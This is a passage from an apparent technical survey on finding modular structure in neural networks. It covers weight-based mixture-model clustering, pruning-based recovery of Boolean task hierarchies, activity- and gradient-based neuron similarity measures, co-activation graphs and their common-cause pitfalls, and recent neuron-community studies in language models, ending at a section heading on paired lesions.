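With ξ = 0.3, only the weights of 0.9 survive in the middle layer of the toy network. Suppose the starting guess is slightly lopsided. Cluster 1 gets 30% of its incoming connections from each neuron in A1 and 20% from each neuron in B1, cluster 2 has the opposite preference, and the guesses for outgoing connections follow the same pattern. A neuron in A2 has two incoming and two outgoing connections, all within A. Its score is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for cluster 1 and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 for cluster 2, so it belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.84. In the re-estimated model, cluster 1 gets 42%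 of its incoming connections from each A1 neuron and 8% from each B1 neuron, which raises the probability to 0.998 in the next round.

Real layers divide less cleanly into clusters, and the result depends on the starting guess. For each layer, the team ran the clustering from ten random starts for 200 rounds each, kept the result with the highest expected log-likelihood, and put each neuron in its most probable cluster.

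One weakness of the model is that it counts only existing connections as evidence. A missing connection leaves q_kc unchanged because any τ raised to the power zero is 1. *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (2008) gives two examples in which Newman and Leicht's algorithm fails because one group has no outgoing links. Watanabe and colleagues replaced the ones and zeros with 0.99 and 0.01 to stabilise the computation, and they removed neurons with no connections.

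### Bundled connections

Many individual connections may run between two clusters. Watanabe and colleagues summarise these as a single "bundled connection", and the resulting diagram is an early dependency map based on weights. They offer four rules for drawing it. Suppose cluster a has l_a neurons, cluster b in the next layer has l_b neurons, and l_ab connections between them survive the threshold.

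1. Draw a bundled connection if there is at least one surviving connection.
2. Draw it if the density r_ab = l_ab/(l_a l_b) is at least a second threshold, ζ.
3. Of the connections that rule 2 allows, keep those with the highest density into b from any cluster in a's layer, or the highest density out of a to any cluster in b's layer.
4. Keep only those that are highest in both respects.

In the toy network with ξ = 0.3, all four possible connections from A1 to A2 survive, so r = 4/(2 × 2) = 1. None survives from A1 to B2, so r = 0. With ζ = 0.3, the value the team used throughout, the map has two separate chains, A1 to A2 to A3 and B1 to B2 to B3.

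That outline is right, but the map omits all the weak links. Switching off A1 lowers B3's activation by 18%, and no edge or path on the map would lead a reader to expect this. If ξ is lowered to 0.1, every connection survives, every density is 1, and all four rules connect every cluster to every cluster in the next layer (rules 3 and 4 because they accept ties). The mixture model can also no longer distinguish the neurons within a layer, because they all have the same pattern of connections. So no threshold lets this map show both strong and weak dependencies and distinguish between them.

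The choice of rule matters too. Suppose clusters C and D feed clusters E and F, and ζ is 0.3:

| Connection | Density | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to E | 0.9 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| C to F | 0.5 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| D to E | 0.6 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| D to F | 0.4 | Kept | Removed | Removed |

Under rule 4, D has no outgoing bundled connection. The team leaves such clusters out of its diagrams as unnecessary, so D would not appear, even though 60% of its possible connections to E exist.

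### Recovering networks that were merged on purpose

To check the method, the team tested it on a network whose correct clusters were known. They generated data from three independent networks, each with 15 neurons in its input, hidden and output layers, and joined the three sets of inputs and outputs into one dataset. They then trained a new network with 45 neurons per layer on this dataset, with an L1 penalty on the weights. Although nothing in the new network's architecture marked the three parts, the method divided each layer into three clusters and linked them into three separate chains, matching the original networks.

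The method succeeded, but under favourable conditions. The team had set the number of clusters per layer to three, so the test didn't show whether the method can find the right number by itself. The data also came from networks that were sparse and fully independent.

In a harder version, the team linked the three previously independent source networks with between one and ten cross-links, each joining a whole cluster in one source network to a cluster in the next layer of another. The method still grouped the neurons almost correctly with up to seven of the twelve cross-links possible in a network of this size. With eight or more, clusters in the same layer shared so many of their connections that the method could no longer tell them apart. The seven-link result also shows that the method can correctly identify a layer cluster that isn't a module, in the sense of being weakly connected to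 the others, as long as its neurons share a distinctive pattern of connections.

### Modularity and generalisation error

Watanabe and colleagues then asked whether clearly divided networks also generalise better. They trained 300 small networks per setting on data with three independent parts and compared each network's modularity with its generalisation error, the error on new data. The modularity measure Q doesn't suit layered networks, so they first replaced the connections with the number of neighbours each pair of neurons shares.

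More modular networks usually had lower error. The correlation R was as strong as −0.61, but it was close to zero (0.04) in one of the nine combinations of L1 penalty and threshold ξ. Some relation was expected because, when the three parts of the data are independent, weights between them can only add error. A network with fewer of these weights will therefore both look more modular and predict better.

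The team's next experiment supports this explanation. They made the second and third groups of inputs increasingly similar to the first by raising a mixing parameter α from 0 (independent) to 0.9.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | −0.58 | −0.72 | −0.59 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.014 | 0.14 |

At α = 0.8, an input in the second group has a correlation of 0.97 with its counterpart in the first. A network can then use either input for the same purpose, so it can predict well without keeping the parts separate, and modularity is no longer informative about error.

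Real data gave a similar result. The team trained networks to predict 18 statistics about Japanese municipalities, such as births and the number of people in work, from 24 others, and R was −0.028. Nearly all of these statistics are counts that grow with the size of the municipality, so the inputs are probably strongly related, which would explain why R was close to zero. The bundled-connection map of the best network suggested, for example, that the network predicted births, deaths and marriages from a group of inputs that included out-migrants and households. This interpretation is based only on the weights, because the team didn't check it by switching clusters off.

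### What the later papers added

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, acknowledge that their map changes greatly with the threshold for bundled connections and that nobody knows the best value. Their new version treats positive and negative weights separately and counts missing connections as evidence. It also measures each cluster's role directly. To measure an input's effect on a cluster, the team replaced the input with its average over the training data and recorded how much the cluster's activations changed. To measure a cluster's effect on an output, they lesioned the cluster by setting its neurons' activations to their averages instead of zero, and recorded how much the output changed.

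They repeated the merging test with two hidden layers, and each recovered cluster affected, and responded to, only its own part of the data, which gives causal support for a structure found from weights. But they measured how inputs affect clusters and how clusters affect outputs, and they concede that the method does not show in detail what one cluster passes to another.

Two other papers from 2018 analysed neurons by their relation to the network's inputs and outputs rather than by their connections. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, split a network's mapping from inputs to outputs into a few main tasks and scored each hidden neuron's contribution to each task. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each neuron by its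 correlations with the inputs and outputs, and merged similar neurons step by step into a tree. The tree contains a division for every possible number of clusters, so the analyst need not choose the number in advance, but the paper gives no criterion for choosing the best division.

### Tasks with a known hierarchy

The merged networks had parts that ran side by side, but many tasks also have levels, with simple results feeding into more complex ones. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested whether clusters can reveal this kind of structure too. They used Boolean functions, which map one string of ones and zeros to another, because these can be drawn as graphs of AND and OR gates, some with negated inputs. Parts of the graph form subfunctions. Two subfunctions are "input separable" if they use different inputs, and a subfunction is "reused" if its result goes to two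 or more places.

Before clustering anything, the team checked whether ordinary training produces the expected structure. In one function, outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 depend only on inputs 3 and 4. A trained MLP has paths from every input to every output, so the team measured the strength of these paths. They multiplied the absolute weights along each path and added up the products over all paths from input i to output j:

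path product(i, j) = Σ over paths of |w₁| × |w₂| × … × |w_n|.

In the toy network, four paths lead from a neuron in A1 to a neuron in A3. Two go through A2 and contribute 0.9 × 0.9 each, and two go through B2 and contribute 0.1 × 0.1 each, for a total of 1.64. The total from the same neuron to a neuron in B3 is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, or 18% of the two totals combined. This share equals B3's loss when A1 is switched off, because every weight is positive and every neuron is active.

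Patil and colleagues trained networks of three widths with one, two or three hidden layers, all of which computed the function perfectly. With one hidden layer, paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than paths between related ones in all three networks. With two or three hidden layers, none of the six networks passed both tests, one for each pair of inputs.

The deeper networks' failure shows that the separation was hard to see in the weights, but leaves open whether the outputs depended on the wrong inputs in any way that mattered. Each test compares only four path products with four others, so it can easily miss a real difference. Path products also ignore signs, so they don't reveal when paths cancel out. Because these networks gave the right answer on every input, the paths from unrelated inputs must have largely cancelled out or been too weak to change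 any answer.

A similar check on reused subfunctions also failed. One function passes everything through three gates and then through two, and a network with hidden layers of three and two neurons can learn it. But in wider networks, nearly all the neurons in a layer were needed to account for 90% of the path products, however wide the layer was.

### Pruning until the structure shows

The team's remedy was to remove everything the network could do without. Pruning connections alone proved insufficient. It separated independent inputs, but it didn't reduce the first hidden layer to the three neurons that the reused subfunction needs, perhaps because the early rounds remove some connections from every neuron and leave none densely connected. So they pruned whole neurons before connections:

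1. Score each hidden neuron by |∂L/∂a × a|, where a is its activation and L is the network's error. This estimates how much the error would change if the activation fell to zero.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, retrain, and repeat until accuracy falls below that of the original network. Then go back one step and continue with smaller cuts.
3. Do the same with connections, removing those with the smallest absolute weights.

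For each network, the team tried 70 combinations of step sizes and kept the sparsest result. This is feasible for small networks but would take a great deal of compute for large ones.

The clustering step relies on the pruning. Each neuron gets a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons in all later layers it can reach by any path. The algorithm repeatedly merges the neurons, or groups of neurons, with the most similar lists, and uses a modified version of Q to choose the number of clusters. Before pruning, every first-layer neuron in the toy network can reach all eight later neurons, so their lists are identical. After pruning removes the weights of 0.1, the neurons of A1 reach only A2 and A3, and those of B1 reach only B2 and B3, so the algorithm can easily separate the two groups.

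Finally, the method merges two clusters in adjacent layers if the connections between them make up a large enough share of both the connections leaving the earlier cluster and those entering the later one. The required share was 90% for Boolean tasks and 60% for tasks with images of digits. Unlike Watanabe and colleagues' density rule, which depends on how many of the possible connections between two clusters exist, this rule depends on how much the two clusters connect to others. A cluster that feeds two others equally sends only half its connections to each, so it stays separate. A reused subfunction can therefore appear as its own cluster.

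### How often the known structure came back

Patil and colleagues first tested the method on four Boolean functions: one with separable subfunctions, one with a reused subfunction, one with both, and one with neither. They ran 36 trials on each, varying the network's width, depth and random starting weights. The method usually recovered the correct structure when the network was deeper than the function's graph.

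The function without parts was a sensible control, because a method that always finds several clusters would fail on it. However, the team had chosen their settings on these same four functions, so the success rates are probably somewhat inflated. Success depended on the settings. For the reused subfunction in networks with two hidden layers, between 0% and 25% of trials succeeded at a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.01, depending on how many examples the network saw per step. At a rate of 0.1, the range was 50% to 100%. Lower learning rates tended to leave too many connections in place. The team's rule for choosing the number of clusters succeeded in 99% of cases, compared with 49% for two standard alternatives.

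In further experiments, subfunctions were easier to find when more outputs used them and harder to find when they shared more of their inputs with each other. The number of layers limited the structure that could appear. In one function, two separable subfunctions fed a third, and two more used its result. Networks with enough layers recovered all three levels, while shallower ones merged the upper two.

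The team also built two tasks from the MNIST digits. In one, the network received two digits side by side and had to classify both. After pruning, 33 of 36 networks consisted of two completely separate parts, one per digit. Filan and colleagues' networks for two-digit images were far less divided, but those networks had to add the digits, and pruning removed a fixed 90% of their weights.

The other task was hierarchical: the network had to recognise two digits from 0 to 7 and then compute three Boolean functions of their binary values. The method found the three output parts in most trials, and in deeper networks it also found the two parts that process the separate digits. But it rarely divided the middle layers correctly, and often put all their neurons in one cluster. Patil and colleagues suspect that the networks were too shallow for the task, although all reached 98% accuracy. The recognised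 digits would pass to the Boolean functions in the middle layers, so the clustering was least reliable where one set of clusters depends on another.

Many unsuccessful trials weren't really errors, because the same Boolean function can have several valid graphs and these trials recovered one with a few more connections than the intended graph. For one function, several graphs were equally economical, so there was no single correct answer. A few networks had structures that the team couldn't match to any valid graph.

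### From recovered structure to ordinary networks

These experiments show that clustering and simple connection rules can recover a known structure when training has made it visible in the weights. This is valuable because much clustering research has no correct answer to check against. But both teams made their networks sparse first, Watanabe and colleagues with an L1 penalty and Patil and colleagues by pruning. It is much less clear what the methods would find in a dense network, where every neuron in one layer has some connection to every neuron in the next.

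Sparsity may expose structure that is already there, or it may create it. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) reports that three pruning methods all increased modularity in image classifiers with randomly generated wiring. In Patil and colleagues' procedure, the network also retrains after every cut, so it can repeatedly reorganise its computation around the connections that remain. The two separate halves in the two-digit networks may therefore result from pruning as much as they reflect how the original networks worked.

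Recent evidence leans towards sparsity helping to create modular structure. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained MLPs with three hidden layers on five related arithmetic rules. For each rule, they kept the weights that mattered most to it, silenced the rest, and tested the network again. Without a sparsity penalty, these sets of weights were large and diffuse, and they only partly preserved performance on their own rule. With a moderate L1 penalty, much smaller sets performed almost as well as the whole network. In the last block of hidden-layer weights, the median score for specialisation in particular rules was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it, while the first block remained mostly shared. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, had a much weaker effect. Shi and colleagues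 studied sets of weights rather than clusters of neurons, so this isn't a direct test of either method, but it suggests that ordinary networks don't simply contain the same specialised parts hidden among small, dispensable weights.

A network without neuron clusters can still have separate parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for parts of a network whose removal would damage one task and spare another, and vice versa. In one kind of recurrent network (a network with feedback connections), the best division of the neurons scored only 0.08 on their index of this two-way effect. When they silenced weighted combinations of neurons instead, the score rose to 0.47. The computations were at least partly separate, but each was spread over many of the same neurons. Clustering neurons would miss a separation of this kind, however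 well it recovered the merged networks and Boolean tasks. However, Saha and colleagues had to know the two tasks in advance and train their search on them, whereas clustering from weights needs no information about the tasks.

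## Clustering neurons by their activity and by their effect on the output

Weights show which neurons can influence each other, but what a neuron does in practice also depends on its bias, on ReLU and on the data. Lange and colleagues therefore compared neurons by their behaviour. Using several definitions of similarity, they measured how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was and grouped similar neurons into clusters. Their "upstream" definitions compare how two neurons respond to the input, and their "downstream" definitions compare how they affect the output. The clusters differed depending on the definition, although the team had expected them to be roughly the same.

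### Four measures of similarity

Write h_i for the activation of neuron i. Each measure gives a number S_ij for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer, based on a set of K images:

- Covariance (upstream): S_ij = |Σ (h_i − h̄_i)(h_j − h̄_j)| / (K − 1), where the sum runs over the images and h̄_i is neuron i's average activation. It is large when the two activations rise and fall together, or when one reliably rises as the other falls.
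- Shared input sensitivity (upstream): S_ij = |average of Σ_p (∂h_i/∂x_p)(∂h_j/∂x_p)|, where x_p is the brightness of pixel p and ∂h_i/∂x_p is the rate at which h_i changes as that pixel gets brighter. It is large when the same pixels drive both neurons.
- Shared output sensitivity (downstream): S_ij = |average of Σ_c (∂y_c/∂h_i)(∂y_c/∂h_j)|, where y_c is the network's score for class c. It is large when both neurons push the same class scores.
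- The Hessian of the loss (downstream): S_ij = |average of ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j|, where L is the network's error. It is large when the effect of one neuron on the error depends on the activation of the other.

The last of these follows the roboticist Hod Lipson's suggestion that a part of a system is less modular the more its importance depends on things outside it. All four take the absolute value after summing or averaging, so a pair of neurons can score zero if their shared effects on different images cancel out.

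Each measure also has a normalised version, Ŝ_ij = S_ij/√(S_ii × S_jj), which runs from 0 to 1. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. Normalised covariance is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Normalising stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result. It also makes the measures unaffected by the kind of weight rescaling that can change a network's n-cut without changing its output.

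In the toy network from the earlier sections, a neuron in A2 has weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 from the four inputs. Its shared input sensitivity with the other neuron in A2 is 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.64, and with either neuron in B2 it is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. The normalised values are 1 and 0.22. The outgoing weights follow the same pattern, so shared output sensitivity has the same values.

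### The modularity score Q

To turn similarities into clusters, the team looked for the division of each layer with the highest modularity score:

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²).

Here e_c is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between members of cluster c, and a_c is the share that belongs to the cluster's neurons, counting their similarity to neurons both inside and outside the cluster. The e terms alone would favour putting every neuron in one cluster, because that cluster would contain all the similarity. The a² terms correct for this by subtracting the share expected within each cluster if similarity were distributed at random between neurons, in proportion to each neuron's total.

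Number the neurons of A2 as 1 and 2, and those of B2 as 3 and 4. Their normalised similarities, leaving out each neuron's similarity to itself, are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | – | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | – | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | – |

The entries add up to 5.76. In the division {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the entries within each cluster add up to 2.00, so e = 2.00/5.76 = 0.347. Each cluster's rows add up to half the total, so a² = 0.25. Q is therefore 2 × (0.347 − 0.25) = 0.19. Q is 0 if all four neurons are in one cluster, −0.25 if each neuron is its own cluster, and −0.35 for the wrong pairs, {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

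Q's baseline is flawed on the weights of a layered network because it counts connections that are impossible there. Similarities avoid this problem, since any two neurons in a layer can be similar. But Lange and colleagues point out that Q was designed for random connections, and it is not obvious that its baseline suits similarities. They treat Q as a rough proxy for modularity and compare trained networks with untrained ones.

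Finding the highest possible Q is intractable for large layers, so the team's algorithm approximates it. It repeatedly splits the layer in two as long as this raises Q, then tries moving single neurons between clusters, sometimes accepting a slightly worse division to escape a local maximum. The algorithm determines the number of clusters itself, and it rarely found more than six in a layer of 64 neurons.

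### Dropout makes neurons into near-copies

The team trained more than 300 MLPs on MNIST digits, varying one form of regularisation at a time:

| Networks | Hidden layers | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | Dropout | Networks per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 of 64 neurons | 9 values, 0.00001 to 0.1 | 7 values, 0.00001 to 0.01 | 14 values, 5% to 70% | 9 |
| Wide | 2 of 256 neurons | 5 values, same range | 4 values, same range | 6 values, 10% to 60% | 3 |
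| Deep | 5 of 64 neurons | 5 values, same range | 4 values, same range | 6 values, 10% to 60% | 3 |

They discarded networks with less than 80% accuracy and added 100 untrained networks of each shape for comparison.

In the basic networks, dropout raised Q far more than either an L1 or an L2 penalty, especially on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The researchers had predicted in writing that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. L2 also raised Q, though they had expected it to hardly matter. They had expected L1 to raise Q by thinning out the connections between groups, but its effect was surprisingly weak, perhaps because the two penalties left the weights about equally sparse. In the deep networks, the difference between dropout and the penalties was even larger on the upstream measures. In the wide networks, dropout still raised Q more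 than the penalties did, but by a considerably smaller margin.

The number of clusters barely changed with dropout, so the rise in Q came from sharper contrast between clusters. Neurons in the same cluster had become nearly identical, possibly so that when dropout turns one off, another can pass similar information to the next layer. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) found a similar effect in a simpler setting, a small network trained to imitate a single neuron with ten inputs. With dropout, the incoming weights of all the network's neurons pointed in just two directions, which didn't happen without it.

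Lange and colleagues concede that this has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. Ten copies of one detector form a tight cluster, but that doesn't suggest a division of labour. Lange and colleagues add that redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights of Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, the strongest effect in both studies is poor evidence that networks divide into parts with different functions.

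### Upstream and downstream clusters disagree

For each layer of each network, the team compared the clusters from all eight measures (four, each with and without normalisation). They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high when one set of clusters predicts the other. Clusters from the upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, as did those from the downstream measures. The upstream clusters agreed little with the downstream ones, including in the wide and deep networks.

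Some of the agreement among downstream measures follows from their formulas. In a ReLU network trained on half the squared error, the Hessian measure and shared output sensitivity are identical, and with other kinds of error they are closely related. This fits the team's finding that much of the downstream agreement was already present in untrained networks. The upstream measures came to agree only through training. Training also brought upstream and downstream clusters slightly closer together.

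Two very different divisions could have almost the same Q, in which case the disagreement would mean little. To check, the team scored the clusters found with one measure on the similarities from another. The results broadly confirmed the split.

A small change to the toy network can produce such a split. Neurons 1 to 4 keep their incoming weights, so 1 and 2 still get most of their input from A1, and 3 and 4 get most of theirs from B1. Their outgoing weights change, so that 1 and 3 send most of their output to A3, and 2 and 4 send most of theirs to B3. The upstream clusters are then {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the downstream clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each division has a Q of 0.19 on the measure used to find it and −0.35 on the other.

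| Cluster in the middle layer | Share of incoming weight from A1 | Share of outgoing weight to A3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 90% | 50% |
| {3, 4} | 10% | 50% |
| {1, 3} | 50% | 90% |
| {2, 4} | 50% | 10% |

A dependency map built on the upstream clusters has clear edges into the middle layer and uninformative edges out of it. A map built on the downstream clusters has the reverse pattern, and both maps are accurate. The mixture model of Watanabe and colleagues uses incoming and outgoing connections together. If it were set to find two clusters, nothing in the method would favor either division.

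So there may be no single correct partition from which to draw a dependency map. An edge from cluster X to cluster Y depends on how X's neurons affect later layers and how earlier layers affect Y's neurons, which suggests grouping X's neurons by their effects and Y's by their causes. But a cluster in a middle layer has both incoming and outgoing edges. One solution is to group neurons only if they share both causes and effects. In the rewired network this leaves four clusters of one neuron each, and a layer with five clusters by cause and five by effect could need as many as 25.

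It is uncertain how far this applies to other networks. MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and Lange and colleagues thought it plausible that the two kinds of similarity would align better in larger models with more structured tasks. In lesion tests by Hod and colleagues, partitions based on weights and on activity gave similar results, so different clusters can still lead to some of the same conclusions.

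Work on language models suggests that the distinction between what activates part of a network and what that part does also holds in larger networks, although this evidence concerns single features rather than clusters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) examined features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Google's Gemma 2 models. It gave each feature an input score, for how well its apparent meaning matched the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well that meaning matched its effect on the text the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to alter the model's output. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant.

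### Co-activation graphs

Lange and colleagues clustered each layer separately, so their clusters say nothing about which groups in different layers belong together. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, dealt with all the layers at once. Their co-activation graph has a node for every neuron, including the output neuron for each class, and can join any two of them, however far apart their layers are. They built it in three steps:

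1. Run the network on a set of test images and record every neuron's activation on every image. For a channel in a CNN, take the average over all positions.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between every two neurons. This compares the rank order of the images rather than the raw activations, so it also picks up relationships that aren't straight lines, as long as one activation tends to rise with the other.
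3. Keep only the edges with a correlation of at least 0.3.

The team chose the threshold by trial and error, aiming to remove weak edges without breaking the graph into pieces, and they acknowledge that it biases the results. Averaging over positions also loses information about where in the image a channel responded.

They applied the method to small CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and to MobileNetV2, a larger image network, which reached 94.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The MobileNetV2 graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2% of all possible pairs. In all ten runs, the Louvain algorithm divided it into the same three clusters, with a Q of 0.489. The output neurons for deer, dog and horse fell in one cluster, those for frog, bird and cat in another, and those for aeroplane, ship, truck and automobile in the third. When the team changed a setting to favour larger clusters, the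 two animal clusters merged. On Fashion-MNIST, tops and coats were in separate clusters from trousers and dresses, while sandals, trainers and ankle boots were in the same cluster as bags.

These groups make sense, but they show only how the ten output neurons were clustered. Horta and colleagues thought it plausible that the hidden neurons in the vehicle cluster detect parts of vehicles, but left this to future work. An algorithm might find the same groups from the outputs alone. If a picture of a truck also raises the score for automobiles, the two output neurons will correlate, and the algorithm could pair them.

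To test the graph, the team ranked neurons by PageRank, which rates a node highly if it has strong edges to other highly rated nodes, and then removed neurons from the top or bottom of the ranking. On all three datasets, removing top-ranked neurons soon reduced accuracy, while many more bottom-ranked neurons could be removed with little harm. A simpler ranking, by the total weight of a neuron's edges, gave inconsistent results and on Fashion-MNIST placed less important neurons above more important ones. So a co-activation graph can help to find neurons that matter to the network as a whole, but the removals did not test whether any cluster depends on another.

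### When two clusters follow the same input

A co-activation graph joins two neurons when their activities are correlated strongly enough, even if neither affects the other. Two neurons in the same layer of an MLP or CNN have no path between them, so neither can affect the other. An edge between them arises either by chance or because the same inputs drive both. An edge between neurons in different layers may reflect a real influence, a shared input, or both.

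Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity in recordings of brains and call it the common-input problem. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, point out that a third neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two others. Even the sign of a correlation can mislead. In their example, neuron A is very active and B quiet in one brain state, and the reverse holds in another. Within each state A's activity raises B's, but the pooled recordings show a negative correlation. (Kording is also one of the three researchers behind the upstream and downstream measures.)

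A common remedy is partial correlation, the correlation that remains between u and v after removing what a third variable z predicts about each:

r_uv·z = (r_uv − r_uz × r_vz) / √((1 − r_uz²)(1 − r_vz²)).

If u has a correlation of 0.9 with z, v has a correlation of 0.8 with z, and u and v have a correlation of 0.72 with each other, the partial correlation between u and v given z is zero, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Their shared link to z accounts for their whole correlation. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* simulates three signals, two of which are not connected to each other but are both driven by the third. These two appear strongly linked, but removing the third signal's contribution substantially weakens the apparent link.

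Mehler and Kording are sceptical of this remedy for brains, where the neurons that nobody recorded vastly outnumber the recorded ones. An artificial network has no unrecorded neurons, so their main objection doesn't apply. There are others, though:

- Controlling for the wrong neuron can create a link. If u and v are independent and a later neuron computes u + v, then for any fixed value of that neuron, u can rise only if v falls, so the partial correlation is −1. *ToolConnect*, a paper on software for analysing cultured neurons, calls this the "marrying-parents effect".
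- It can also hide one. In the original toy network, A1 affects A3 mainly through A2, so controlling for A2 removes most of the dependency in question.
- With many neurons, partial correlations are hard to estimate. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, gave this as a reason for using ordinary correlations when they built a similar graph over all the hidden neurons of MLPs. Near-copies make matters worse, because controlling for a neuron's copy leaves almost nothing of the neuron itself.
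- A trained network normally has no randomness, so the input determines every activation. Controlling for the input completely would leave no variation to correlate.

Other measures of association have the same common-cause problem. Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses, but it would still link two clusters that merely share an input. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that the two measures gave similar results for neurons in the same layer.

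Intervention is more direct because overwriting a cluster's activations makes them independent of whatever normally drives them, so any change in a later cluster must come from the intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found large differences between the coefficients used to select features and the measured effects of steering those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and in four sets of comparisons they had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs.

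### Activity-based clustering in 2025 and 2026

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) later applied activity-based clustering to networks that control a simulated taxi and a cleaning robot. It built separate co-activation graphs for different sets of situations, such as those in which the taxi completes one job and those in which it completes two. Q ranged from 0.23 to 0.37, and the clusters overlapped by 93% to 97%, which Gross and Spieker took as a sign that the same regions of the network handle both sets. But the graph for one job used only 12 situations. With a sample that small, a correlation between two neurons must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so many of that graph's edges may be noise.

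*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons from all the layers of three Qwen2.5 language models. Its algorithm sorts neurons and texts at the same time, so that each group of neurons is highly active on its own group of texts, and it favours groups of similar size. With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 20.8 on this objective, compared with 12.9 for the best standard method, but the standard methods weren't designed to maximise that objective. The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group, so the modules are "decoupled" partly because the method requires it. It groups neurons by when they are active, so it could miss differences in their effects on the output.

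*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ran similar algorithms on correlations between neurons in transformers and found neither clustering nor routing among the neurons that process rare words.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped 46 tasks by how much they engage the same neurons, and tried to rule out one possible common cause. Tasks with similar wording might share neurons for that reason alone, so the study compared all 1,035 pairs of tasks on four measures of prompt similarity. It concluded that prompt similarity did not drive the grouping, though this can't exclude other common causes.

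*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) provides the closest test of whether activity clusters are related to influence between layers. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each block of a transformer reads and adds to. The paper clusters the entries in this list by correlation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, then computes how a small change in each entry before a block alters each entry after it. The clusters capture more of this pattern of influence than random groups of the same sizes do.

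A control with an untrained OLMo model weakens this support for correlation maps. Its clusters beat random groups in all 32 layers, by a wider margin than in any trained model. One likely reason is that each block adds to its input and passes the result along, so in an untrained model each entry depends mostly on its own previous value. With training, entries whose correlations spread over several clusters came to have an unusually large effect on the next layer. This pattern was detectable in none of OLMo's 32 layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activity graphs include an untrained network whenever possible. Horta and colleagues' study did not include one.

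Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, clustered neurons using both their activity and their effect on the output, then tested the clusters by intervention. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top next-word prediction. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and influences the prediction. They took the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and clustered the resulting graph.

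They then switched off each candidate cluster on new prompts to see whether the prediction changed. They also did the reverse, switching off all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that are almost always important, to see whether the prediction stayed the same. One cluster of six neurons in six layers favours words beginning with a vowel after "an". Switching it off changed most predictions substantially, while switching off six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping only the cluster and four of the almost always important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, largely preserved the predictions.

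Such clusters accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. This improves on correlation alone but leaves most prompts unexplained. An edge in this graph still shows only that two neurons matter on the same prompts, not that one feeds the other. The interventions also showed that the six "an" neurons were largely redundant, since removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several together could disrupt the prediction.

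## What is lost when two clusters are switched off together

Lesioning one part of a network at a time would miss neurons that can stand in for one another, like the six behind "an", so it helps to lesion two parts at once. In 2020, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* lesioned the layer clusters of a small image network singly and then in pairs, and used the losses in accuracy to draw a dependency map. It also reported the loss for every pair on the map, so readers can check how well the map follows from the data.

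### Single lesions

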